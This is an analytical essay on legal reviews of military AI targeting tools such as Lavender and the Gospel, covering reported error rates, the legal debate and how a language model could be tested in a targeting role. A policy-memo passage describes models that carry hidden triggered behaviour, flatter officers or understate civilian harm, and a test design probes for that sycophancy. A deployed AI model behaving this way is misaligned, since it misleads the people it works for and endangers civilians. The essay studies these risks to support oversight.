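Governments have started to discuss these problems with each other. Australia convened three meetings of experts on reviewing autonomous weapons, and at the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development, Acquisition, Deployment* describes a discussion the ICRC held in Kyiv in April 2026 about weapons that many groups develop and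 modify, as Ukraine's small drone makers do. SIPRI (2026) suggests that states speeding up their purchases of military AI should use the new purchasing procedures to meet their legal obligations. For example, a contract could require the manufacturer to supply fresh test results with every retrained model.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Article 36 is harder to apply to two Israeli systems, Lavender and the Gospel, because neither is a munition. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks marked people to their homes. A test designed for cameras would not suit Lavender because it works from records, not images.

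Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and a sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. In their account, the army accepted that error rate, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

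The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, describes evaluation stages that include legal advisers.

The two accounts conflict most sharply over how much checking took place. Their disagreement about the name matters less, because a database that combines sources and scores people could be what the officers called an AI system. The military has not published an error rate or an average review time, and no independent investigator appears to have inspected the system. The officers' figures are specific, but they come from anonymous sources. Shoker and Dorsey repeat the figures of 37,000 and 20 seconds, but that doesn't confirm them.

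If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. The time matters less than what the officers checked, which was the target's sex. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, or people who had the same name as a militant or used his old phone. Many of them would be men, so that check would not reveal the mistake.

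According to one of Abraham's sources, the number of people marked depended on where staff set the threshold. If they lowered it to get more names, the 10% figure from the old sample would no longer apply to the list.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides this kind of targeting into stages: deciding who legally counts as a target, classifying a person as one, and identifying and locating that person. Errors can build up across stages. If 90% of the names were right and the location was correct for 90% of those, only 81% of strikes would be aimed at a real fighter in the right place. Neither percentage would reflect a mistake in the legal definition. If staff labeled a civilian employee of Hamas as a fighter, Lavender could reproduce their labels perfectly and still put a protected person on the list.

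The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, so a 10% error rate doesn't settle whether the army broke it. That also depends on whether staff could have checked more. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 50 analysts about three weeks. Analysts may have made more mistakes without Lavender, but nobody has published the comparison.

A house may become a lawful target because fighters use it, and stop being one when they leave. Writing about autonomous weapons, the ICRC warns that judging an object by its use depends on context that doesn't fit well into a general target profile. The same problem applies to the Gospel's lists of buildings. A reviewer would have to learn how old the Gospel's information was, as well as how often it was right.

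### Does decision-support software need a review?

Buchan argues that Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? require legal review. They help staff find people and buildings to attack, so they directly affect Israel's ability to attack, even though people make the final decisions. He would exempt AI that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The British process also supports reviewing targeting software, since its examples of things that require review include "software used for processing target data". The *JUSTICE* article also concludes that the Gospel invites review as a means of warfare.

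The view that decision-support tools need no legal review has some support in practice. American policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. The ICRC paper leaves decision-support tools outside its scope, though it doesn't claim that they need no review. Liu (2024), in *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight*, calls the legal position ambiguous and reports allegations that Israel used at least eight such systems in Gaza. A definition broad enough to include these tools could also cover the spreadsheets, email and telephones that officers use to plan strikes, and a handful of military lawyers can't review them all.

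Assaad and Dorsey support legal reviews, but they argue that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass one, because the problems come mostly from how staff use them and how quickly. People could lawfully use almost any list of suspects if they checked every name carefully.

Buchan's answer is still better. A system that supplies thousands of names for attack affects an army's ability to fight more directly than a sighting device, which Britain reviews. A lawyer could also make approval of Lavender conditional on a fixed threshold, a second source for every name, a minimum time for each check and a fresh sample every week. Assaad and Dorsey would be right that such conditions work only if commanders follow them, but investigators could compare the commanders' conduct with written limits instead of arguing about what careful use would have been.

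Whether Israel reviewed these systems is unknown. The *JUSTICE* article claims that Israel, unlike the United States, has not adopted legal reviews. Buchan counts it among the states that conduct them, as do Goussac and Liivoja. Buchan also quotes an Israeli diplomat who told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews were the best way to ensure that weapons were lawful. The statement makes their account more convincing, but it does not show whether Israel reviewed Lavender, since a state can review its missiles without reviewing its databases.

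Under the definition, the database behind the Minab strike could count as a means of warfare because its records were used for targeting, but it dates from the 1980s and is hardly new. A review of its replacement could require every entry to show when it was last confirmed. The American policy would not require that review, because a database is not a weapon system.

### The case that decision support is neglected

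Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that policymakers have neglected the military risks of these tools because people assume that a system which only advises leaves human judgment intact. But by the time an officer decides, the software may already have determined which targets appear, in what order, and with what estimate of civilian harm. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support, name an individual responsible for each engagement, and require legal reviews of the software as a "means or method of warfare".

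The main concern is with frontier models. An enemy might corrupt a model's training data or plant behavior that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Training might also lead a model to rank targets that are easy to confirm above important ones, or to give officers the answers they want and understate civilian harm. Researchers have seen failures like these in experiments, but there is no public evidence that any of them caused a strike on civilians.

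If the officers' account is true, an ordinary error rate and a hurried check would have been enough to make Lavender dangerous. The memo's call for legal reviews would suit Lavender as well as Claude, but its proposals against hidden behavior and scheming objectives would do little for a system that scores people from their records. "Neglected" fairly describes American rules on decision support, but it is less fair to the British process, which already named target-processing software in 2016.

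### Testing a language model in the same role

A reviewer could test Lavender by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the people it marked. Officers can ask a language model anything, so it has no normal use to review until the reviewer defines its role, including the files it may read, the questions officers may ask and what they will do with the answers.

Testers also need a collection of old target files for which investigators know the truth. It should include schools, clinics and homes as well as barracks, and some of the records should be out of date. Testers could then count the model's errors on protected sites and outdated records, and check whether rewording the question changes its answer. They could also plant a false report in some files to see whether the model treats it as true.

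To test whether the model's answers shift toward what officers want to hear, the testers could run 300 files on protected sites twice, adding a sentence to each file the second time stating that the commander believes the site is a barracks. If the model classified 12 sites as military the first time and 36 the second, the added sentence would have raised its error rate from 4% to 12% without providing any evidence.

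The officers need testing too. Suppose they wrongly approve 3% of protected sites when working alone and 5% with the model's help. The model would have made the process worse, even if it made fewer mistakes than the officers when each was tested separately. Testers would have to give the officers realistic time limits, since a check that works in 10 minutes may fail in 20 seconds.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the software to keep a readable record of its reasoning. Investigators could use it after a bad strike to see which file the model had relied on. The record can't replace the error rates, because it may show a convincing reason that had little to do with the model's answer. All the tests would have to be run again for every new version, and the test files kept secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

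### The four questions

Article 36 applies to a narrow perception system built into a weapon, however small the model. Whether a detector or target list that only advises people needs a legal review depends on the country. Britain's published process covers software that handles target data, while American policy covers weapons and weapon systems.

A legal review requires enough evidence to foresee what a weapon will do in normal use. Britain's lawyers ask for test results, and Australia has added a step that calls for performance data in different conditions. But no treaty sets a minimum precision or a maximum false-alarm rate.

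The state that wants a weapon conducts its own legal review of it. Britain's arrangement is fairly strong, with two lawyers outside the service chains of command, but they still work for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry also has an AI ethics panel that offers advice and challenge, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Governments rarely publish their reviews, and no international body inspects them. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could at least disclose when they hold reviews and what standards they apply, which would reveal little about the weapons.

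A legal review can stop a state from fielding a weapon, because a state may not lawfully use a weapon that international law prohibits in every circumstance. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja write that if a review finds a weapon's normal use unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favor of using it. A target detector is more likely to be approved with conditions, which protect civilians only if commanders know about them and someone checks that commanders comply.
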